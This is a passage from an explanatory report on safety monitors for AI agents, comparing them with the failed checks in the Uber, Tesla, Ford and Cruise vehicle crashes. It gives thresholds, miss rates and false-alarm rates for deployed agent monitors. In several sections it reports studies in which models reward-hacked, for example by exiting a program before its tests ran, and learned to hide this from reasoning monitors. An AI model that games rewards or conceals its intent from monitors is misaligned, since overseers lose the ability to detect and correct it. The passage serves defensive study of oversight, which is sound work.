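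An auditor that rereads the whole trajectory at every step also needs more computation. For a run of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each, it processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for a monitor that reads each step once. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the auditor's total. A model that stores its processing of earlier text can avoid most of the rereading, but the trajectory still has to fit in its context window. The accumulator that Dubey tested keeps only a small summary of the past and takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, including the time to collect its signals.

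*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) proposes having a second model keep short notes on anything relevant to safety and update them after each step. A judge then reads the notes instead of the full history. Like any summary, the notes can lose information. A later update may overwrite an early clue that looked unimportant when it appeared.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a monitor with a shadow memory, whose safety rate on one benchmark fell from 78% to 55% as conversations grew longer. The paper's own method, which gives the judge both the full trajectory and a compressed version of it, fell only from 79% to 76%. But that method compresses the whole trajectory at once, including later events, while a live monitor has to choose what to keep before those events happen. A developer can reduce the risk of losing something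 important, with little extra computation, by storing the complete tool log, updating a running total at every step, and having a model read the full log only when the total is high or the next action can't be undone.

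## Making the check independent and able to notice bad inputs

Even a monitor that keeps a record of every step is useless if someone has switched it off, and not much better if it fails whenever the system it monitors fails. Crash investigators have found both problems. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a second braking system that might well have saved her, but Uber had disabled it. Tesla's driving software checks whether the cameras' view is impaired, but in several crashes that check apparently failed to detect the conditions that were impairing it.

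### The brakes that Uber switched off

Uber built its test vehicle from a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with a collision-avoidance system called City Safety. The version on this car used a radar and a camera to detect obstacles, including pedestrians and cyclists. It warned the driver and braked if the driver did nothing. The system worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control.

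Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for this. Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to decide which command took priority if both systems tried to brake at once.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, with different speeds and angles. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver didn't respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

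Those results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and its model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also at the limit of City Safety's speed range. According to the NTSB, the system could protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and slow the car by at most 28 mph before impact. The car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, so the full reduction would have left an impact at about 15 mph, which is still far less dangerous than the actual impact at 39 mph. The warning would also have sounded about a second and a half before the operator looked up on her own.

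City Safety was much simpler than Uber's software, but it didn't rely on any of the parts that went wrong, so Uber's changing labels, discarded tracking history and one-second hold on braking would not have affected it.

Engineers later solved both technical problems. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for when both systems trigger emergency braking. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, City Safety stayed on while Uber's software drove. The NTSB concluded that switching City Safety off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

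Developers of agents can run into the same two problems. A monitor that writes warnings into the agent's context may change what the agent does next, even when the warning is wrong. Two protective systems may also conflict, for example if one restores a database from backup while the other freezes it for inspection. The easiest solution is to turn one of them off, but the developer should first list everything that system protects against and identify what will provide each protection instead.

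### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. For the camera-only system, it developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing the cameras and alert the driver. This monitors the driving software's inputs, checking whether the cameras' view is clear enough regardless of what the software then decides to do.

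NHTSA has linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to possible failures of this system. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the driving software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

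Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The estimate also suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In April 2025, Tesla also announced direct photon counting, a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

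NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2026) aimed to assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". According to KSL's news report *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

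In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the check, and for the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust. It also asked which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, though the title alone isn't evidence of what Tesla knew.

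Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them. By early December, there seemed to have been no recall, and the investigation was apparently still open.

A check that relies on the camera's own pictures can recognise only problems that are visible in them, as mud on the lens usually is. Low sun might hide one dark car but leave the lane markings clear, so the picture looks good enough to drive by. Glare doesn't affect radar, so a radar echo from a spot where the camera shows empty road would be a sign of a problem that isn't visible in the picture. NHTSA hasn't established that Tesla's check failed because it relied on the camera's pictures. A poorly trained detector, or a threshold set too high, could have produced the same crashes.

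### When two sensors have to agree

The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 had both a camera and radar, but it still detected a stationary Hyundai far too late. Its BlueCruise module recorded the two sensors' combined output five times a second.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined data |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
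| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably another car that had just swerved round the Hyundai. The system gave every detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The collision warning had no such requirement, but the system requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB couldn't establish whether the driver received it. Even full braking from the moment of detection, 0.4 seconds before impact, would have cut the car's 72 mph speed by only about 9 mph.

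The forward camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar alone. However, a still image from that camera, taken one second before the crash, shows a vehicle about 100 feet ahead, while the module recorded no vehicle ahead at that moment. Investigators could make out the vehicle in a copy of only 120 by 160 pixels, though they knew what to look for.

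The car also checked whether anything was blocking its camera. Those readings were normal and may well have been correct. Software can fail to recognise what is in a usable picture, so a check on input quality would not have helped here.

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but bridges and other fixed structures can produce false detections of stationary ones. Manufacturers may therefore design cars to delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary vehicle. This prevents false alarms but can cancel the benefit of a second sensor.

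Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 20% of stopped cars, independently of each other. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the system misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If both must agree, it misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, which is worse than using one sensor alone. But requiring agreement reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, the system brakes needlessly in about 2% of them when either sensor can trigger the brakes, and in 0.01% when both must agree.

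A developer who has two models review an agent's actions faces the same choice. Blocking an action only when both models object reduces interruptions, but a blind spot in either one is then enough to let a harmful action through.

### The cost of shared errors

A harmful action gets past a monitor when the agent makes a mistake and the monitor misses it:

P(both fail) = P(agent wrong) × P(monitor misses, given agent wrong)

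Suppose an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong and a monitor misses 10% of those errors. Undetected errors then make up 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all actions. If the monitor shares many of the agent's blind spots, it might miss 60% of the errors, which would raise the figure to 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Over 10,000 actions, that is 300 undetected errors instead of 50.

The same monitor might miss 10% of the errors that testers planted in a set of logs but 60% of those that this agent makes on its own, because the agent tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the monitor. A developer therefore needs to measure the miss rate on the agent's real errors, but these are scarce, so the estimate is rough. If a monitor misses 3 of 30 real errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%.

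The miss rate can also rise when the agent improves. Suppose an agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 actions: 400 ordinary slips and 100 errors caused by a misconception that the monitor shares. The monitor misses 10% of the slips and all of the errors caused by the misconception, or 140 errors (28%). A new version of the agent makes only 100 slips but still makes the 100 errors caused by the misconception. The monitor now misses 10 slips and all 100 of the other errors, or 110 out of 200 (55%). The agent makes 60% fewer errors, but the number the monitor misses falls by only 21%.

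### Fixed rules, second models and self-review

Developers usually choose among three kinds of checker for an agent's actions, or combine them.

| Checker | Where it is likely to share the agent's errors | What else it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on tool calls | Where a rule relies on something the agent wrote | Anything the rule's author didn't foresee |
| A second model | On hard cases, and whenever both models read the same misleading text | Rare problems, and some it was told to look for |
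| The same model reviewing itself | Almost everywhere | Errors it accepts because they are its own |

A fixed rule is ordinary software that examines a tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In the staging-server example, any deletion would trigger the rule, which would check whether the server is on the company's list of production machines and block the command if it is. In tests on coding agents, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions and added only milliseconds of delay.

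A rule like this doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so faulty reasoning can't make it allow a mistake. But it has to identify the server independently of the agent. If the rule read the agent's notes, it would find the word "staging" at step 13 and allow the deletion.

Rules also depend on how well their author anticipated the agent's behaviour. An agent can delete the same orders with a shell command, a Python script or a function stored in the database, and a rule that searches for one form of command will miss the others. Giving the agent a database account without permission to delete is more reliable, because the database then refuses the deletion whichever method the agent uses.

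Writing rules takes time, and Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Those rules identified 87% of risky code. Rules written by a model may have gaps in areas where the model is weak, but a person can read and correct them before use, which is much easier than reviewing every judgement a model makes during a run.

A second model can catch problems for which nobody wrote a rule, but it is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between larger and more accurate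 models from different companies. A monitor from another supplier is therefore less independent than it seems.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the judged models' ability. These studies mostly used questions with short answers, so a developer can't use their figures to estimate how often a monitor will miss a bad tool call. The coding predictions that Kaddour and colleagues collected are closer to agents' work, and there too, agreement between models was poor evidence that they were right.

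Using a different model as the monitor also doesn't help if the problem is in the text that both models read. Suppose the company's internal guide wrongly lists db-04 as a staging server. The agent reads the guide and treats db-04 as staging, and a monitor that reads the agent's transcript will probably make the same mistake. Text planted in a web page to mislead the agent may also mislead the monitor. A small model that can look up db-04 in the server inventory may be a better check than a large one that has only the transcript.

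It helps if the monitor forms its own view before it sees the agent's, because it may simply accept a fluent explanation that it reads first. For example, it could work out from the raw tool log what kind of server db-04 is, and only then read the agent's explanation. If the two disagree, that is a useful warning for the developer.

Self-review needs the fewest resources of these checks, but it is the least independent. The model is likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge when it reviews an action as when it chose it. It also seems to review its own work less strictly. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in a user's message. The 14 models tested were on average about 64% less likely to correct an error when it appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which suggests that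 the models could recognise these errors but didn't check for them. The models were open-weight and didn't use extended reasoning, and current models may do better.

Self-review in a fresh context can still catch a mistyped folder name or a missing step, but it is much less likely to catch an agent's false belief about, for example, which server it is using.

### Truncated, stale and missing tool output

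An agent's tool results play the same role as a car's sensor data, and they can be wrong without looking wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that have placed no orders in the past year. The agent requests a list of accounts that have ordered, and the tool returns the first 1,000 of 2,600. The agent then deletes every account that isn't on the list, including 1,600 active ones. It reasoned correctly from the list it received, so a second model that reads the transcript will find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

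The software that runs the tools is best placed to catch this, because it can compare the result with information the agent never sees.

| Fault | What the agent sees | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | A list that looks complete | Compare the number of rows received with the total number of matches |
| Stale output | Plausible figures from yesterday | Attach the time of the data and reject anything too old for the task |
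| Failed request | An empty list | Report success or failure separately from the results |
| Partial failure | Results from two servers out of three | List which servers answered |

Confusing a failed request with an empty result is especially dangerous. If a search for programs that use a folder times out and returns an empty list, the agent may conclude that nothing uses the folder and delete it. The tool should return a clear error, and the monitor should block any deletion that relies on the failed search.

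Default values can cause similar confusion. When the Ford's module detected no vehicle within 150 m, it filled in the vehicle's type as "Moving". An engineer who knew this could ignore the entry, but a program that read only that field would wrongly register a moving car ahead. Uber's software made a more serious substitution when it treated unidentified objects as stationary. A tool that can't determine a value should return "unknown", and the agent's software should treat that as a reason to stop or investigate further.

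Another way to test an input is to include an entry whose correct value is known. The company could create a dummy customer account that places an order every hour and always sorts last in the list. If the account is missing, the list is probably truncated. If its latest order is a day old, the data is stale. This test works even when the faulty output looks normal. It won't catch every gap, because the tool could return the dummy account and still omit real ones from the middle of the list.

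### When several agents share the checking

Adding more reviewers doesn't help if each of them relies on the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on.

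Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other. If one reviewer checks every action and misses 10% of errors, two such reviewers should let through only 1%, provided their mistakes are independent. But if each checks only half the actions because the other is there, each misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of errors. Together they let through 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which is about three times as many as the single reviewer who checked everything.

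In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, group chats and mutual critique did not reliably solve the problem. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both make it harder for an agent to assume that a problem is someone else's responsibility. For the staging-server task, a coordinator could assign one agent to confirm the identity of every server before a deletion, and the tool software could block all deletions until that agent had recorded the evidence.

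In Tempe, too, Uber's designers relied on the operator and the operator relied on the software. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the passenger recorded events and served as a second observer. Uber also made its safety team independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. A company that deploys agents could do the same, so that the people who decide whether a monitor stays on don't have targets that become harder to meet when it interrupts a task.

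### Training that weakens the monitor

A monitor can also lose its independence if developers use it to train the agent. If they penalise the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training rewards the agent equally for behaving better and for misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training on coding tasks, a model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before its tests could run. A second model that read its written reasoning was good at catching this, because the first model often stated its plans there. The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. They recommended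 against applying strong penalties to a model's reasoning, even though avoiding them means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

The effect can occur without formal training. A developer who tries 20 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest alarms can't tell from the alarm count alone whether that version is the safest or the one whose errors the monitor is worst at detecting.

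One remedy is to keep a separate monitor that developers don't use to train the agent or to choose between versions. If alarms from the monitor used in training fall by 80% but alarms from the separate one fall by only 10%, most of the apparent improvement is probably the agent learning to avoid triggering the first monitor. Developers have to use the separate monitor sparingly, because it becomes a little less independent each time they change the agent in response to its results.

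## Setting alarm thresholds without suppressing real alarms

A monitor that is independent and keeps a record of every step can still fail if its designers delay its response. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, but withheld braking for one second, as its engineers had designed it to do.

### Uber's one-second hold

Uber's software followed a rule the company called action suppression. According to the NTSB, the software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would require exceeding its own braking limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration or 5 m/s³ for jerk. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second because Uber expected the operator to have already seen the hazard.

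If the danger remained after that one second and the software could still avoid a collision within its limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't avoid one, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking fully to make the crash less severe.

Together, these rules almost guaranteed a weak response to a real emergency. By definition, an emergency needed more braking than the software could apply, and a car that keeps heading for the same obstacle needs even more a second later. The software could therefore brake hard only if the situation eased during that second, for example because the pedestrian sped up. In Tempe it did not ease. The car covered 18 of the remaining 22 metres during the hold, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

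An earlier alert would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator happened to look up about a second before impact, but she turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An operator who was already watching the road might have used the extra second better, because without an alert she could not tell whether the car was about to brake or was delaying braking.

### The false alarms Uber feared

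Uber used the hold because a false alarm could make the car swerve or brake violently when nothing was wrong. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, can cause rear-end collisions. Cummings reported in IEEE Spectrum that phantom braking had affected self-driving cars from many manufacturers, as well as cars with driver assistance. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y.

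Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to suffer rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of cars driven by people. Phantom braking may not be the cause, since experts at first attributed such crashes to drivers following too closely. The complaints are drivers' own accounts, and all these figures are at least three years old. Still, they are enough to show that Uber was responding to a real problem.

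The hold delayed true and false alarms alike, so the vehicle lost a second of braking in every real emergency. The hold could prevent a needless stop only if the extra second of data showed that the hazard wasn't there.

After the crash, Uber shortened the hold in steps, testing the effect, and then removed it. The software now also brakes as hard as it can to soften a crash it can't prevent. Uber told the NTSB that neither false alarms nor hard braking for nonexistent hazards had increased.

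This suggests that the hold had been preventing few false alarms, but the evidence is limited. It comes from Uber, whose cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber had also improved the software's path predictions, which could have reduced false alarms by itself. Low speed also makes it easier to decide whether to brake. Under the new braking limits, a car at 25 mph can stop in about 11 m, compared with 32 m at the speed in Tempe, so the software can wait until an object is much closer and its path is clearer.

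The gradual removal is worth copying. A developer who suspects that an agent's monitor raises too few alarms can lower the threshold a little at a time and count the false alarms after each change.

### How likely harm must be before the monitor acts

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an action will do harm, C_false the cost of intervening when nothing is wrong, and C_miss the cost of failing to intervene when something is. If the monitor intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

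p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The alarm threshold is a 50% probability of a real problem if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful.

When an agent is about to move a folder to the trash, which is reversible, the monitor can raise an alarm that makes the agent spend one minute checking which programs use the folder. If the monitor raises no alarm and a program does need the folder, someone will spend four minutes putting it back. The alarm threshold is therefore a 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% probability that a program needs the folder.

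In the staging-server example, the company has no backup of the 40,000 deleted orders. Looking up db-04 in the server list also takes one minute. Suppose reconstructing the orders from emails and bank records would take 500 hours, or 30,000 minutes. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 30,000), or about 0.003%.

No monitor can reliably estimate a probability that small, so the agent should look up the server before every such deletion, whatever the monitor's score. If the only response were to wake an engineer, and that lost 60 minutes, the threshold would be 60 ÷ 30,060, or about 0.2%. Each response needs its own threshold, and the same monitor can trigger a lookup at a low score and a call to an engineer at a high one.

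The formula applies when intervening always prevents the harm. If intervening prevents only a fraction e of the harm, C_miss becomes e × C_miss and the threshold rises. On the road, waiting for more evidence makes the estimate of p more accurate but reduces e, because the car has less room to stop. Waiting doesn't reduce e for an agent that hasn't yet run its command.

A good threshold can't fix a monitor that is poor at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed software patches. One version kept probabilities separate from judgments of how bad each kind of error was, and applied the threshold in ordinary code outside the model. When wrongly accepting a patch counted as equal to wrongly rejecting one, this version accepted 58% to 68% of patches. When wrong acceptance counted as ten times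 worse, the threshold for rejection fell to a 1 in 11, or 9%, chance that a patch was bad, and every version of the reviewer rejected everything. That is the correct decision if the reviewer can't show that any patch is safe enough, but it doesn't help the developer, who could reject every patch without a reviewer.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over a million actions:

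- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. An engineer who investigates a hundred of them and finds one real problem may conclude that the monitor is useless and raise the threshold until the alarms stop.

That could be a mistake. The alarm has raised the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.9%, which is far below the 20% threshold for moving the folder but about 270 times the threshold for deleting the orders. It therefore justifies a one-minute lookup before deleting the orders, but not before moving the folder.

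Some types of action are also harmful more often than others. Reading a file rarely does damage, whereas perhaps one deletion in 100 is a mistake. With the same monitor, an alarm about a deletion would be right 48% of the time. If the monitor raised no alarm, the probability of harm would still be 0.1%. That is about 30 times the threshold for deleting the orders, so even with a good monitor, the lack of an alarm is not enough reason to skip the lookup.

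### Error rates of monitors on deployed agents

Developers of coding agents have published some of the most direct measurements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. It first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, this time writing out its reasoning.

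The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

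With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same cases, so its results are probably a little better than they would be on new ones.

An outside test, reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse figures. Its scenarios varied how risky an action was and how many things it affected. Of 253 actions, 142 should have been blocked. Claude Code missed 81% of those and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were of kinds that Claude Code allows without running the monitor. The monitor missed 70% of the harmful actions it checked. These scenarios were much harder than ordinary work, so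 the results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test cases.

The next table applies these error rates to a million actions, again assuming that 100 are harmful.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 93 | About 85,000 |
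| Claude Code, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | About 4,000 |
| Claude Code in the outside test | 81% | 19.8% | 19 | About 198,000 |

In the outside test, 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would make about 0.01% of blocks correct. Developers should therefore distrust any share of correct alarms measured on a test set full of harmful actions.

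Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the monitor blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in test sessions, far more than people blocked when approving prompts by hand. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the monitor with invented attacks. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in real use. The post gives no new false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitor started blocking more harmless actions.

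The post reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and cites this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate work. False alarms alone could produce that rate. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models without it, so there were very few successful attacks for the monitor to prevent.

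OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing a set boundary. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. These figures measure how rarely the reviewer interrupts but not how often it is wrong, since the 1% of actions it rejects could be mostly harmful or mostly harmless.

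OpenAI's monitor for its own staff's coding agents raises far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of trajectories would have raised at least 200,000 alerts, too many for a safety team to investigate. The miss rate is harder to judge. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but that check covers only problems somebody noticed.

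### Alternatives to withholding the alarm

Uber's hold and Claude Code's second stage both allow time to check an alarm, but Uber's software paused the protective action while the car kept moving towards the pedestrian, whereas Claude Code pauses the risky action. A car in traffic can't do quite the same, but it can slow down while its software checks. One second of moderate braking at 2 m/s² takes about 4.5 mph off the speed and has little downside if the alarm turns out to be false.

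Even when there is time for a second check, it can let harmful actions through. In the table, the second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but misses 10 more harmful actions, or one for every 7,800 false alarms removed. The second stage is therefore worth using unless a miss does more than 7,800 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is probably not the case for most commands. For the deletion of the orders, a miss does 30,000 times as much harm, so a developer should look up the server as soon as the first stage raises an alarm.

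Making false alarms less disruptive also allows a lower threshold. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Anthropic notes that even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

Another option is to alert at once and act later. Uber's software already did this in less urgent situations, such as when the car was about to leave the mapped area. The operator heard an alert before the software began to hand over control. But in an emergency, the operator heard nothing for the first second. An agent's monitor could send an alert at the first sign of trouble, let the agent continue with work that can't do damage, and hold only the deletion. Nobody will read 10,000 alerts carefully, so the earliest ones should go to other software,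 which could require stricter checks on the agent's next few steps.

A developer can also decide in advance which actions deserve the most scrutiny. The framework that Partnership on AI published in September 2025 uses three factors:

- **Stakes** are high if the agent handles sensitive data, can create legal liability or affects someone's health, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text.
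- **Reversibility** is low for payments, deletions and sent messages, and high for work in a test environment.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design lets it do. They are broad if it chooses and combines tools freely or keeps memories between sessions, and narrow if it follows a fixed workflow.

The framework fits the formula, though it gives no numerical thresholds. High stakes and low reversibility make a missed failure more harmful, while broad affordances make failures more likely and harder to spot. For the company in the staging-server example, the framework might lead to these checks.

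| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise last month's orders | Low | Yes | Record it in the log |
| Rename a folder of test files | Low | Yes | Quick filter, acting only on strong suspicion |
| Email 5,000 customers | High | No | Detailed review of the text and the recipients |
| Delete orders | High | No | Look up the server every time |

Claude Code sorts actions in much the same way. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check by the monitor, because reading changes nothing and users can review and undo edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the monitor. According to Anthropic's August post, the monitor is now designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

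This saves time but depends on sorting the actions correctly, as shown by the 51 missed actions that skipped the monitor in the outside test. An edit to a settings file is easy to undo until an automatic process copies it to the live website, so the developer should classify the edit by what happens after it rather than by the file's folder.

### Suppressing alarms through training

Training can also suppress alarms, as Baker and colleagues showed in their experiment at OpenAI. Google later did the same by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

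The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training:

- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning
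- signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%
- the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

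In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the quoted comparison covers only the wording, so it doesn't establish that the penalty made the model hack more. A model may learn to do that anyway if hacking earns rewards. An unmentioned hack also doesn't prove that the model was hiding something, because a model may use a familiar shortcut without writing about it. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but fewer alarms were no longer evidence of better behaviour.

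*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, to explain why penalties can have this effect even when they never apply to the reasoning. An agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle to get round.

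The choice of threshold can therefore affect what an agent learns. Suppose an agent gains an extra 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 20 points if it is caught. If the monitor catches 60% of violations, the agent loses an average of 2 points per violation, and training discourages them. If the developer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the monitor then catches only 40%, the agent gains an average of 2 points per violation, and training encourages them.

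## Choosing what the agent does when the alarm sounds

A well-timed alarm helps only if the fallback it triggers is safer than carrying on. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while performing a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a crash.

### How a safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

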